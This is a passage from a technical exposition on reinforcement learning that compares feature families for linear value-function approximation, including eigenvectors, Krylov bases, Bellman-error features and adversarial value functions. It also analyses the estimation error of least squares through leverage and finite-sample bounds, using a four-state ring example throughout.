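The proof uses the weighted inner product ⟨x, y⟩ = Σₛ μ(s)x(s)y(s). Expanding v in the eigenvectors, with coefficients aⱼ, gives ⟨v, Lv⟩ = Σⱼ λⱼaⱼ². The misfit is the sum of aⱼ² over j > k. Each λⱼ in that range is at least λₖ₊₁, so the misfit is at most ⟨v, Lv⟩/λₖ₊₁. Running the process backwards doesn't change ⟨v, Pv⟩, so ⟨v, Lv⟩ = ⟨v, v − Pv⟩ = ⟨v, r̄⟩, which is at most ‖v‖‖r̄‖. Because v has no constant part, λ₂‖v‖² ≤ ⟨v, Lv⟩ ≤ ‖v‖‖r̄‖, and therefore ‖v‖ ≤ ‖r̄‖/λ₂. Substituting this shows that the misfit is at most ‖r̄‖²/(λ₂λₖ₊₁), which completes the proof.

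On the ring, ‖r̄‖² is 0.1875 and v is (0.625, −0.125, −0.375, −0.125). With one constant feature, the error is 0.1406, which is below the bound of 0.1875. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't alternate between two groups of states. It does on the ring, but the proof above doesn't need that assumption.

The eigenvalue λ₂ is small when the environment has a bottleneck, such as two large rooms joined by one door, so the guarantee is weaker for poorly connected environments. The bound depends on λ₂ because it allows general dynamics. If the process looks the same forwards and backwards, L is I − P and v = L⁻¹r̄, and the error is at most ‖r̄‖²/λ²ₖ₊₁, which doesn't involve λ₂ when k is at least 2. The general bound can't fall below ‖r̄‖²/(2λ₂), because no eigenvalue of L exceeds 2, even though the true error is zero when k = S.

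Giorgi and colleagues tested the effect of connectivity on a 15 × 15 grid with a goal in one corner. They added 1 to 50 walls by removing random links while keeping the grid connected, and repeated this with 5 random seeds. They then projected the exact value function onto k = 20 eigenvectors. As the number of walls grew, λ₂ fell and the error rose. The same happened with eigenvectors learned from samples, for which their full theorem has an additional error term. The simulation supports a link between connectivity and error, but it doesn't isolate the effect of λ₂, because removing links tends to lower the other eigenvalues too, including λ₂₁.

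### The Krylov basis

A designer who knows both P and r can build features from the reward. The simplest choice is the Krylov basis, a standard tool for solving large systems of linear equations, which Petrik proposed for value functions. It consists of r, Pr, P²r and so on up to Pᵏ⁻¹r, the expected rewards 0, 1, 2, …, k − 1 steps ahead. The first k terms of the series for V are multiples of these features, and what remains is

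V − (r + γPr + … + γᵏ⁻¹Pᵏ⁻¹r) = γᵏPᵏV.

If we weight the states by the stationary distribution, then ‖Px‖ ≤ ‖x‖ for every x, because averaging can't increase the mean square of a function and one step of the process leaves the distribution unchanged. The truncated series therefore has a squared error of at most γ²ᵏ‖V‖². The projection is at least as accurate, so the same bound holds for the approximation error.

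With γ = 0.9 and 20 features, the factor γ²ᵏ is 0.015. With γ = 0.99 it is 0.67, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 230 features. Some environments come very close to this bound. One example is a one-way loop of 1,000 states with a reward in one of them. The feature Pʲr is non-zero only in the state j steps before the reward, so 20 features are all zero in the other 980 states. With γ = 0.99, they leave almost exactly 0.67 of ‖V‖² unrepresented.

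For symmetric P the guarantee is much better, because the projection can choose weights other than γ, γ² and so on. Any prediction from the Krylov basis leaves a misfit of the form p(I − γP)V, where p is a polynomial of degree at most k with p(0) = 1. The truncated series corresponds to one such polynomial. Petrik's error bound uses Chebyshev polynomials, which stay as small as possible over an interval. The interval here runs from 1 − γ to 1 + γ and contains the eigenvalues of I − γP. With γ = 0.99 and k = 20, using Chebyshev polynomials lowers the factor in the bound from 0.67 to 0.014.

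A basis with k much smaller than S can also represent V exactly. Petrik notes that this happens once k equals the degree of the minimal polynomial of I − γP, which for symmetric P is the number of distinct eigenvalues. The ring's P has three distinct eigenvalues, so three basis vectors are enough: V = r + 4.74 Pr + 4.26 P²r. The table compares approximation errors on the ring for three ways of choosing features.

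| Features | Largest τⱼ | Largest \|dⱼ\| | Krylov basis | Krylov bound γ²ᵏ‖V‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 3.941 | 5.18 |
| 2 | 0.017 or 0.142 | 0.017 | 1.136 | 4.19 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 |

The second row has two entries under the largest τⱼ because two singular values are tied. A designer who doesn't know the reward can't tell which of the two patterns will help. The Krylov basis approximates V poorly at first because most of V is a constant produced by rewards far in the future, and the basis's first two features, r and Pr, cover only the first two steps.

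Petrik adds a few top eigenvectors to the Krylov basis to capture the long-run behaviour that the early Krylov vectors miss. Adding even the constant feature alone makes a large difference. P leaves a constant unchanged, so the error from the remainder γᵏPᵏV then depends only on the deviation of V from its mean. If P is symmetric and its other eigenvalues are at most 0.9 in absolute value, each application of P multiplies the size of this deviation by at most 0.9. With γ = 0.99 and k = 20, the squared error is then at most 0.01 times the original squared deviation.

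In Petrik's two-room experiment with a smooth reward and γ = 0.99, eigenvectors were more accurate than the plain Krylov basis for the first 10 features, but the Krylov basis was much more accurate after that. Computing 50 Krylov vectors took 0.24 seconds, compared with 2.99 seconds for 50 eigenvectors. Petrik gives no reliable rule for how many eigenvectors to add.

### Features from the Bellman error

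The Bellman error of a prediction v is r + γPv − v, the amount by which v fails to satisfy the Bellman equation. One way to build features is to fit the weights for the current features, compute the Bellman error of the resulting prediction, add that error as the next feature, and repeat. Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, study features built this way, called Bellman-error basis functions. They fit the weights at the temporal-difference fixed point, where the prediction equals the projection of its one-step update.

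Starting from r, the procedure produces features with the same span as the Krylov basis, a result that Parr and colleagues credit to Petrik. If the current features span r, Pr, …, Pᵏ⁻¹r, then γPΦw is the only term in the Bellman error r + γPΦw − Φw that can lie outside that span, and the only new direction it can add is Pᵏr. The bounds for the Krylov basis therefore also hold for these features.

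Parr and colleagues also split the Bellman error according to its cause. Using the features as a small linear model of the environment, they predict the immediate reward as Φa and the average next feature values PΦ as ΦM, with the vector a and the k-by-k matrix M fitted by least squares. The two residuals are the reward error Δᵣ = r − Φa and the feature-prediction error Δ_Φ = PΦ − ΦM. Solving the small model exactly gives the temporal-difference fixed point Φw, and its Bellman error is

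Δᵣ + γΔ_Φw.

Multiplying the misfit V − Φw by I − γP gives the Bellman error, r − Φw + γPΦw, so the misfit is Ψ times the Bellman error. Under the stationary weighting, Ψ lengthens a vector by at most a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The approximation error is therefore at most the squared length of the Bellman error divided by (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 the divisor is 0.0001, so a small Bellman error does not by itself show that the values are accurate.

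Two features on the ring illustrate the split. The constant feature predicts its own next value perfectly, so Δ_Φ is zero and the whole Bellman error, (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), is reward error. The feature r represents the reward perfectly but can't predict its own next value, which is 1/2 in states 2 and 4, where r is zero. Its Bellman error, (0, 0.45, 0, 0.45), comes entirely from feature prediction. Like the constant feature, any set of eigenvectors of P has zero feature-prediction error, and its fixed point is the exact value function of the projected reward Φa.

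The two parts of the Bellman error can also cancel. If the only feature is the value function V itself, the Bellman error is zero even though both parts are usually non-zero. Reducing only one part can therefore make the prediction worse.

Parr and colleagues used the split to explain why proto-value functions can perform poorly. On a 50-state chain, the current values of the proto-value functions predicted their next values well, but a small number of these functions couldn't represent the reward. On a version of blackjack with a discount of 0.999, proto-value functions added in their usual order didn't match the reward until the last ones were included. Bellman-error features, which include the reward from the start, reduced the error fairly quickly. These experiments used the exact P and r, so sampling noise didn't affect the comparison.

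### Features for many policies

For a single policy and reward, one feature is enough to represent the value function V exactly, because V itself can be the feature. In *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019) find this solution unsatisfying because they think features should serve a broader purpose, such as evaluating the series of policies an agent produces as it improves. They therefore look for k features that minimise the largest approximation error over all policies for a given reward.

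For a given set of features, the largest approximation error over all policies is reached by one of finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. The value functions of all policies form a region in S-dimensional space, and each corner of its convex hull is the value function of a deterministic policy. The squared distance from a point to the span of the features is a convex function, so its largest value over the region occurs at a corner. Bellemare and colleagues call these corners adversarial value functions. Each one maximises a weighted sum of state values in which the weights can be negative, so the corresponding policy can produce high values in some states and low values in others.

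"A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning" proves that an environment with S states has at most 2^S adversarial value functions. For the 104-state four-rooms grid in the paper's experiments, the limit is about 2 × 10³¹. Finding even one adversarial value function for a given set of weights is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The paper therefore replaces the largest error with the average error over a chosen distribution of value functions. The best k features are then the top k principal components of that distribution, which are the top k eigenvectors of the average of VVᵀ.

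This result also covers proto-value functions. If the policy is uniformly random and a reward of 1 is placed in a randomly chosen state, the value functions are the columns of Ψ and the average of VVᵀ is ΨΨᵀ/S. The top eigenvectors of this matrix are the top left singular vectors of Ψ. The choice of distribution thus determines which features are best.

Bellemare and colleagues trained networks on the four-room grid to produce 16 features by predicting different sets of value functions. Features trained on 1,000 adversarial value functions represented rooms and the paths between them. Those trained on the value functions of 1,000 random deterministic policies were poor, because almost all such policies keep the agent away from the goal. Features trained on a single value function mostly resembled that function, and an agent using them failed to learn a good policy even with more features.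 The features trained on adversarial value functions performed about as well as proto-value functions, which ignore the reward.

### What the designer needs to know

The families differ in the information they require and in how widely the resulting features apply.

| Features | Required knowledge | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Top singular vectors of Ψ | P for the policy | Any reward, one policy |
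| Proto-value functions | Which states are neighbours | Any reward in the same environment |
| Eigenvectors with the largest \|dⱼ\| | P and r | One reward, one policy |
| Krylov basis | P and r | One reward, one policy |
| Bellman-error basis functions | The Bellman error in every state | One reward, one policy |
| Adversarial value functions | r, and P for every action | One reward, all policies |

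A learning agent has to estimate P and r, and Mahadevan and Maggioni point out that errors in those estimates carry over to features built from them. They consider a graph of neighbouring states easier to learn than P, and the graph's eigenvectors remain usable when the reward changes. They agree that features for planning with an accurate model should use the reward.

Large state spaces are also an obstacle for the exact forms of all these methods because, as Petrik notes, the feature vectors can't be written out when there are too many states to list.

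## Estimation error: what a finite sample costs

With a finite sample, the fitted weights differ from w⋆ by an amount that depends on which states the agent samples and how noisy their returns are. Suppose the agent draws n start states independently and uniformly at random, and the returns have the same variance σ² in every state.

### The leading term in large samples

A change of features shortens the calculation. Let u(s) be a vector of k new features that span the same space as the old ones, chosen so that the average of u(s)u(s)ᵀ over all states is the identity matrix. The weights change, but the best and fitted predictions do not. Each return is then

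yᵢ = u(sᵢ)ᵀw⋆ + ε(sᵢ) + ηᵢ,

where ε(sᵢ) is the misfit and ηᵢ is the noise. Substituting this into the closed form for ŵ gives

ŵ − w⋆ = Q⁻¹g, with Q = (1/n) Σᵢ u(sᵢ)u(sᵢ)ᵀ and g = (1/n) Σᵢ u(sᵢ)(ε(sᵢ) + ηᵢ).

With these features, the estimation error is |ŵ − w⋆|², the squared distance between the two weight vectors. Q is a sample average whose mean is the identity, so for large n the estimation error is close to |g|².

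The terms of g are independent and have mean zero. The misfit is perpendicular to every feature, so u(s)ε(s) averages to zero over the states, and the noise averages to zero within each state. All the cross products in |g|² therefore vanish on average, leaving

E|g|² = (1/n) × (1/S) Σₛ |u(s)|² (ε(s)² + σ²).

The quantity |u(s)|²/S is the leverage h(s), the squared length of the projection of state s's indicator vector onto the span of the features. The leverages add up to k, because |u(s)|² averages to the trace of the k-by-k identity matrix. For large n, the average estimation error is therefore approximately

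[kσ² + Σₛ h(s)ε(s)²] / n.

The first part comes from noise in the returns, and the second comes from the misfit. The misfit is uncorrelated with the features over all the states, but in a random sample the two are usually correlated by chance, and least squares fits that correlation as if it held over all the states.

For the constant feature on the four-state ring, every leverage is 1/4, and the formula gives (0.533 + 0.142)/n = 0.675/n. This is exact for every n because Q is always 1. If the agent instead starts equally often in each state, the misfit cancels exactly and the error falls to 0.533/n. *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2011) makes the same point about regression in general, where misfit does not affect the expected estimation error if the inputs are fixed in advance and the same inputs are used for evaluation.

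For other features the formula is only approximate. In the earlier noise-free example with two states and feature values 1 and 2, the leverages are 0.2 and 0.8 and the misfits are 0.4 and −0.2, so the formula gives 0.064/n. The exact average error for one sample is 0.2125, more than three times the formula's value. For ten samples the exact error is 0.0091 and the formula gives 0.0064. For 100 samples the two agree to within about 3%.

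### Leverage, coherence and effective dimension

Leverage measures how much one state can influence the fit. If the agent observed one return from every state, adding 1 to the return from s would raise the fitted value at s by h(s). When h(s) is 1, the fit reproduces that return exactly, and when h(s) is near 0, the fitted value at s depends almost entirely on the returns from other states.

Le Lan and colleagues summarise the leverages by the effective dimension,

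d_eff = S × maxₛ h(s).

The largest leverage is at least the average, k/S, and at most 1, so d_eff lies between k and S. Dividing d_eff by k gives the coherence, which Candès and Recht used in studying when a low-rank matrix can be recovered from a few of its entries. The table gives these quantities for some simple features, the last two in an environment with 1,000 states.

| Features | k | Leverages | Effective dimension | Coherence |
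|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1/S everywhere | 1 | 1 |
| Indicator of one state | 1 | 1 in that state, 0 elsewhere | S | S |
| One-hot | S | 1 everywhere | S | 1 |
| Ten blocks of 100 states | 10 | 1/100 everywhere | 10 | 1 |
| One state alone, the other 999 together | 2 | 1 and 1/999 | 1,000 | 500 |

The noise part of the leading formula, kσ²/n, doesn't depend on how the leverage is distributed. The constant feature and the indicator of one state both give σ²/n, but the formula needs many more samples to become accurate for the indicator, because only one sample in S comes from the state that determines its weight. With fewer than about S samples, the agent may have no information about that weight.

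Random sampling can also waste samples when coherence is high. *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators* (2026) compares it with every other way of choosing the inputs that doesn't depend on the noise. In large samples, a better choice can reduce the noise error by at most a fraction 1 − 1/κ, where κ is the coherence, so there is almost nothing to gain when κ = 1. When the feature is the indicator of one state, an agent that always starts in that state gets n useful returns instead of about n/S, which reduces the error by a factor of S.

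The misfit part of the formula connects the two errors. No leverage exceeds d_eff/S, so

(1/n) Σₛ h(s)ε(s)² ≤ (d_eff/n) × (1/S) Σₛ ε(s)² = d_eff × approximation error / n.

The two sides are equal when all the leverages are equal. They can also be equal when the leverages differ. Suppose there are 1,000 states and a single feature that is 1 in two of them and 0 elsewhere, and the misfits are 1 and −1 in those two states and 0 in the others. The two states each have leverage 1/2, so d_eff is 500. The approximation error is only 0.002, but the misfit part is 500 × 0.002/n = 1/n, so the two sides are equal.

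The inequality can also be very loose. The indicator feature of one state has d_eff = S, but its misfit part is zero because it fits that state exactly and has no leverage elsewhere. Any state with leverage 1 has zero misfit.

Adding a feature therefore adds σ²/n to the noise part of the estimation error, but it can also lower the misfit part by reducing the misfit itself. On the ring, adding the contrast between states 1 and 3 to the constant feature lowers the approximation error from 0.142 to 0.017. The misfit part falls less, from 0.142/n to 0.035/n, because the average leverage doubles.

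### A bound for finite samples

The leading formula gives an average, and only for large n. Theorem 1 of Le Lan and colleagues gives a guarantee for a specific sample size. Let δ be the probability of failure that we are willing to accept, let c = log(3/δ), and write A for the approximation error. If

n ≥ 8 d_eff log(6k/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk of the fitted prediction is at most

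A + 384 c (d_eff/n) A + 48 σ² (2k + 3c)/n + (64/3)(d_eff/n²) c² maxₛ ε(s)².

The constant σ² has a slightly different meaning here. The theorem assumes sub-Gaussian noise, meaning E exp(tη) ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every real t. Large errors are then at least as rare as for a normal distribution with variance σ², and the noise's actual variance is at most σ².

The first term is the approximation error, and the other three bound the estimation error. The term with 384 corresponds to the misfit part of the leading formula, with the largest leverage in place of the individual leverages. The σ² term corresponds to kσ²/n, and its 3c allows for unlucky noise. The last term accounts for the chance of sampling a state with an unusually large misfit. The largest squared misfit is at most S × A, so for any value function the last term is smaller than the term with 384 once n exceeds cS/18. For δ = 0.05, this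 threshold is about 0.23 S.

The sample-size condition ensures that the sample reliably determines all the weights. With one-hot features, A is zero and the bound reduces to the noise term, but the agent must still visit every state. The condition becomes n ≥ 8S log(6S/δ), or about 94,000 samples for 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, although about 10,000 are enough to visit every state with 95% probability.

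Features with low effective dimension d_eff can need far fewer samples. Le Lan and colleagues show that if d_eff is close to k and the approximation error falls geometrically as features are added, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows more slowly than S. In that case, the last term of the bound is at most about (k/n²) × S × A, so keeping it small requires a sample size of order √(kS), ignoring logarithmic factors.

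### How the proof works

The proof starts from the identity ŵ − w⋆ = Q⁻¹g and bounds three random quantities. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/3.

The matrix Chernoff inequality bounds the eigenvalues of a sum of independent random matrices that have no negative eigenvalues. Here the matrices are u(sᵢ)u(sᵢ)ᵀ, and each has a single non-zero eigenvalue, |u(sᵢ)|², which is at most d_eff. The probability that the smallest eigenvalue of Q is below 1/2 is then at most k exp(−n/(8 d_eff)). Setting this bound equal to δ/6 gives the sample-size condition, and the other δ/6 bounds the probability that the largest eigenvalue exceeds 4. When the smallest eigenvalue is at least 1/2, multiplying a vector by Q⁻¹ at most doubles its length, so |ŵ − w⋆| ≤ 2|g|.

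The vector Bernstein inequality bounds the misfit in g. It limits the length of a sum of independent mean-zero vectors in terms of their total variance and the maximum length of any one vector. The vectors u(sᵢ)ε(sᵢ) have a mean squared length of at most d_eff × A, which produces the term with 384. Their length is at most √d_eff times the largest misfit, which produces the term with 1/n².

To bound the noise part of g, the proof holds the sampled states fixed. The squared length of this part is then a quadratic form in η₁, …, ηₙ, which the Hanson–Wright inequality bounds when the noise is sub-Gaussian. The bound depends on the trace and largest eigenvalue of the form's matrix, which the proof controls using the upper limit on Q's eigenvalues. This gives the noise term, where k comes from the trace and c from the allowed failure probability.

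Adding the three lengths and squaring the sum gives the theorem. The inequality (a + b + c)² ≤ 3(a² + b² + c²), which holds for any three numbers, separates the terms but introduces a factor of 3.

### A numerical test

With 20 features of equal leverage, k = d_eff = 20. For δ = 0.05, the sample-size condition is n ≥ 160 × log(2,400), or 1,246 samples. At that size, the theorem multiplies the approximation error by 1 + 25.2, and the noise term is 2.0σ². The leading formula gives an average estimation error of only 0.016(A + σ²).

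The coefficient 384c × 20/n falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 31,000. For smaller n, the theorem cannot rule out an estimation error larger than the approximation error, even without noise. The theorem correctly shows which quantities matter and how the error falls with n, but its constants are too large for choosing the number of features or samples.

Most of this gap comes from the proof method. *Nonparametric Regression on Fixed-Cardinality Subsets* (2026) analyses least squares on a finite set of inputs with equal leverages. It bounds the contribution to the average error from samples for which the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least 1/2. For these samples, the estimation error is at most 4|g|². The mean of |g|² equals the leading formula for every n, so their contribution to the average error is at most four times that formula.

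A 95% guarantee follows from this average. With 1,246 samples, Q fails the eigenvalue condition with probability at most 0.05/6. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds 24 times its mean with probability at most 1/24, which is the remaining 5/6 of 0.05. So with probability at least 0.95, the estimation error is at most 24 × 4 = 96 times the leading formula, or 1,920(A + σ²)/n. The corresponding coefficients in Theorem 1 are about 31,400 for A and 2,510 for σ².

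The simpler bound grows like 1/δ as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks, while the bound in Theorem 1 grows only with powers of log(1/δ). At δ = 0.001, Theorem 1 gives the better bound for both A and σ².

### When some states are sampled more often

An agent that follows its policy reaches some states more often than others. Let μ(s) be the probability of sampling state s, and use the same weights to define w⋆ and both errors. Le Lan and colleagues extend their bound to any μ that is positive in every state. With μ_min for the smallest probability, the extended version replaces d_eff by

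d_eff / (S μ_min)

in the two misfit terms and leaves the noise term unchanged. Under uniform sampling S μ_min is 1, which gives back the original theorem.

The extended theorem retains the condition n ≥ 8 d_eff log(6k/δ), but its proof uses the larger sample size 8 d_eff log(6k/δ)/(S μ_min). Suppose there are two states with one-hot features, and the agent samples the second state with probability one in a million. For δ = 0.05, the stated condition requires 88 samples, which will almost certainly all come from the first state and leave the second weight undetermined. The condition used in the proof requires about 44 million samples.

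Dividing by μ_min can also be too pessimistic. Define the leverage relative to μ as ℓ(s) = φ(s)ᵀ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹φ(s), which equals S h(s) under uniform sampling. The same derivation as before gives the leading term

[kσ² + Σₛ μ(s)ℓ(s)ε(s)²] / n.

For the constant feature, ℓ(s) is 1 in every state, however rarely the agent visits some of them. For the same feature, d_eff/(S μ_min) is 1,000 in an environment with 1,000 states where the least-sampled state has probability one in a million. The largest ℓ(s) is the sharper measure, and Hsu and colleagues use it in their theorem.

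If the agent can choose its start states, it can remove the effect of high leverage on the misfit part. *Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression* (2026) studies regression in which inputs with more leverage are more likely to be selected, and each selected input gets a weight inversely proportional to its selection probability, which keeps the averages unbiased. Suppose the agent still aims to minimise the error with all states weighted equally, and picks state s with probability h(s)/k. The misfit part of the leading term is then exactly k × A/n, because the selection probability cancels the leverage. The noise part is still kσ²/n.

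### How noisy returns can be

To apply their bound to value functions, Le Lan and colleagues state that σ² ≤ V²max/4, where Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ) and rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax. This limit on σ² appears to be too small by a factor of 4. By Hoeffding's lemma, a variable confined to an interval has a σ² of at most a quarter of the interval's squared width. Returns can range from −Vmax to Vmax, a width of 2Vmax, so the limit should be σ² ≤ V²max.

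A simple example reaches this larger value. In the start state, the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One leads to a reward of Rmax at every step from then on, and the other to −Rmax. The return is Vmax or −Vmax, with mean 0 and variance V²max. The smaller bound would be correct if all rewards were between 0 and Rmax.

Either bound can greatly exceed the actual noise. On the ring, V²max/4 is 25, while the variance of the returns is at most 0.589. This value is also a valid sub-Gaussian constant σ², because each return is a sum of independent terms that are present or absent with equal probability.

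The variance of returns usually differs between states, although Theorem 1 assumes identically distributed noise. Its proof still works if the noise is independent once we fix the sampled states and σ² is large enough for the noisiest state. Hsu and colleagues state their noise condition in this form. The leading formula can use the separate variances σ²(s):

Σₛ h(s)(σ²(s) + ε(s)²) / n.

A noisy state therefore adds more error if its leverage is high. With the constant feature and the contrast between states 1 and 3 on the ring, the leverages are 3/4 in states 1 and 3 and 1/4 in the others. Returns from states 1 and 3 are also less noisy, so the noise part is 1.010/n, slightly below the 1.066/n from multiplying the average variance by k.

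Returns from a single trajectory violate the independence assumption more seriously. When an agent records the discounted return from every state it visits in one long run, neighbouring returns share almost all of their rewards, because each return equals the immediate reward plus γ times the next return. The states are also dependent, since each one determines where the agent can go next.

With the constant feature on the ring, the average of n overlapping returns over a long run is approximately 1/(1 − γ) = 10 times the average reward. The walker has an independent 1/2 chance of a reward at every second step and no chance at the steps in between, so the variance is 1/(8n) for the average reward and about 100/(8n) = 12.5/n for the average return. The variance with independent returns was 0.675/n, so it takes about 18 overlapping returns to match the precision of one independent return.

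For the same number of steps, overlapping returns can still give a smaller error than independent ones. At γ = 0.9, each independent return needs its own run of about 50 steps, after which the remaining rewards are negligible. A total of n steps therefore yields only n/50 independent returns, with an error of about 34/n, compared with 12.5/n for one continuous run. But applying Theorem 1 to overlapping returns as though they were independent would overstate the reliability of the fit.

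### Comparison with other regression bounds

Theorem 1 of Le Lan and colleagues is a simplified form of a result by Hsu and colleagues, which they acknowledge could also be used to derive it. The earlier theorem requires n > 6 d_eff (log k + t) under uniform sampling and holds with probability at least 1 − 3e⁻ᵗ. It bounds the noise part by

σ²(k + 2√(kt) + 2t)/n,

multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 as n grows. The misfit part keeps the sum Σₛ h(s)ε(s)² instead of replacing every leverage with the largest. The bound is therefore much tighter when the states with high leverage have little misfit.

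The table compares the bounds for 10,000 samples in the same example, with k = d_eff = 20 and equal leverages. It leaves out the terms that decrease as 1/n².

| Estimation error | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Leading formula, average | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Markov's inequality, 95% guarantee | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Hsu and colleagues, 95% guarantee | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Le Lan and colleagues, 95% guarantee | 3.1 | 0.25 |

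The bound of Hsu and colleagues combines its two parts by adding their square roots and squaring the result, which gives at most twice the sum of the parts. Without noise, their bound on the estimation error falls below the approximation error at about 4,600 samples, instead of 31,000.

Both theorems improve on an older type of bound in which the approximation error is multiplied by a constant greater than 1. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, quotes a classical version for predictions clipped to a known range, which bounds the excess risk by 8A plus a term of order k(log n)/n. Even with unlimited data, this bound allows an excess risk of eight times the approximation error. That is acceptable if the designer adds features as the sample grows, so that A also tends to zero, but not if the features are fixed.

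Le Lan and colleagues compare their theorem with bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. Those bounds fall only like 1/√n. They also depend on the largest |φ(s)|², and so on the scale of the features, whereas leverage depends only on their span. Le Lan and colleagues call their bound sharper for all representations because it falls like 1/n, but it is sharper only when n is large enough relative to k.

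A slower rate can be unavoidable if there is no limit on the number of features. Suppose the features can represent V, every feature vector has length at most r, and the best weights have length at most B. Hsu and colleagues show that ridge regression then has an error of order σrB/√n, which matches the best possible rate and doesn't depend on k. This error is smaller than kσ²/n until n exceeds about k²σ²/(rB)². If σ = rB, the crossover is at 400 samples for 20 features and 4 million for 2,000 features.

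For the noise part alone, exact results are available. Suppose that the features can represent V exactly and that the feature vectors have a normal distribution with mean zero. The average estimation error is then

σ²k/(n − k − 1), for n > k + 1.

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof. With the inputs fixed, the noise error is σ² times the trace of the product of the true feature covariance and (Σᵢ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹. For normal features, the mean of this inverse is the inverse of the true covariance divided by n − k − 1. The mean of the product is therefore the k-by-k identity divided by n − k − 1, and since the identity has trace k, the expected noise error is σ²k/(n − k − 1).

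With 20 normal features and 100 samples, the exact error is 0.253σ², compared with 0.200σ² from the leading formula, kσ²/n. With 40 samples it is 1.05σ² instead of 0.50σ², and with 22 samples it is 20σ² instead of 0.91σ². *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) finds the same growth in a more general setting. For least squares, its formula becomes σ²k/(n − k), which is 1/(1 − k/n) times the leading formula. But at the 1,246 samples that Theorem 1 requires, the exact error for normal features is less than 2% above the leading formula.

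Mourtada shows that normal features are nearly the most favourable case. Add one new input to the n sampled ones, and let ℓ̂ be its leverage within this enlarged sample. If the noise variance is constant and the features can represent V, the average estimation error is

σ² E[ℓ̂/(1 − ℓ̂)].

All n + 1 inputs are interchangeable, so ℓ̂ has mean k/(n + 1). Because x/(1 − x) is convex, variation in leverage raises its average, so the error is at least σ²k/(n − k + 1). *An elementary analysis of ridge regression with random design* (Mourtada and Rosasco, 2022) uses the same interchangeability to analyse ridge regression without matrix concentration inequalities such as the matrix Chernoff bound.

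Mourtada also covers features that cannot represent the target exactly. The average estimation error is then at most the leading formula, with a constant of exactly 1, plus a remainder of order (k/n)^(3/2). This bound holds under regularity conditions, which require that the feature vectors rarely fall close to any hyperplane through the origin.

No finite environment with two or more features satisfies those conditions, because the agent could draw the same state n times, and the sample would then determine only one combination of the weights. Mourtada proves that in such cases no method has a bounded average error over all possible weight vectors, because the undetermined weights could be arbitrarily large.

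When rewards are bounded, the value function is too, so the problem usually has little practical effect. On the ring with one-hot features and 100 samples, the probability of missing a given state is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. If the agent predicts 0 for an unsampled state, the squared error there is below 10, and data sets that miss a state add less than 10⁻¹¹ to the average estimation error.

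## Which features and how many: the two errors measured together

The best number of features minimises the sum of the approximation and estimation errors, and it depends on the sample size.

### The ring with one to four features

The singular vectors for the four-state ring are, in order, the constant, the contrast between states 1 and 3, the contrast between states 2 and 4, and the alternating pattern. Suppose returns have variance σ² = 1 in every state, about twice the ring's actual average. The leading formula for the estimation error, [kσ² + Σₛ h(s)ε(s)²]/n, gives the following totals.

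| k | Effective dimension | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total, n = 8 | Total, n = 40 | Total, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1423 | 1.142/n | **0.285** | 0.171 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0173 | 2.035/n | **0.272** | **0.068** | 0.022 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0173 | 3.052/n | 0.399 | 0.094 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4/n | 0.500 | 0.100 | **0.010** |

One feature is best with up to 7 samples, two with 8 to 113, and four with 114 or more. Three features are never best, because the third only adds noise for this reward. When returns are less noisy, fewer samples are needed to justify more features. With the ring's actual variances, which are lower, the switch to four features comes at 63 samples.

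The formula is rough at small n, so the totals for n = 8 are approximate. With four features, a set of eight samples has a 38% chance of missing at least one state, which leaves that state's value undetermined. With two features, averaging over all possible sets of eight samples gives a noise error of 0.32, compared with 0.25 from the formula. An exact calculation moves the first switch from 8 samples to 11, and the second from 114 to about 118.

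The second and third singular values are both 1, so with k = 2 the designer keeps only one of the two tied features. If that feature is the contrast between states 1 and 3, the largest leverage is 3/4, so the effective dimension is 3. The contrast between states 2 and 4 also gives an effective dimension of 3, but it does not help for this reward. The approximation error stays at 0.1423, and the total error at n = 40 is 0.196, worse than with the constant alone.

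Any mixture of two singular vectors with the same singular value is also a singular vector. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) mixes the two contrasts equally. Together with the constant, it gives every state a leverage of 1/2, and the effective dimension is 2. But the approximation error is 0.080, and the total error at n = 40 is 0.134, about twice the total for the contrast between states 1 and 3. A lower effective dimension therefore doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

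A designer who knows the reward can do better with the Krylov basis. Its first three vectors represent V exactly, so the total error is 3/n. For 56 or more samples, this is lower than every total in the table.

### How the best number of features grows with the sample

Suppose that the approximation error falls as a power of the number of features, A = Ck^(−β), and that the sample is large enough to ignore the misfit part of the estimation error. The total is then

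Ck^(−β) + kσ²/n.

Setting its derivative with respect to k to zero gives

k = (βCn/σ²)^(1/(β+1)).

The best k therefore grows as n^(1/(β+1)). At this k, the approximation error is 1/β times the estimation error, and the total error falls as n^(−β/(β+1)). A larger sample justifies fewer extra features when the approximation error falls faster with k. If β is 1, four times as many samples justify twice as many features and halve the total error. If β is 3, it takes 16 times as many samples to justify twice as many features.

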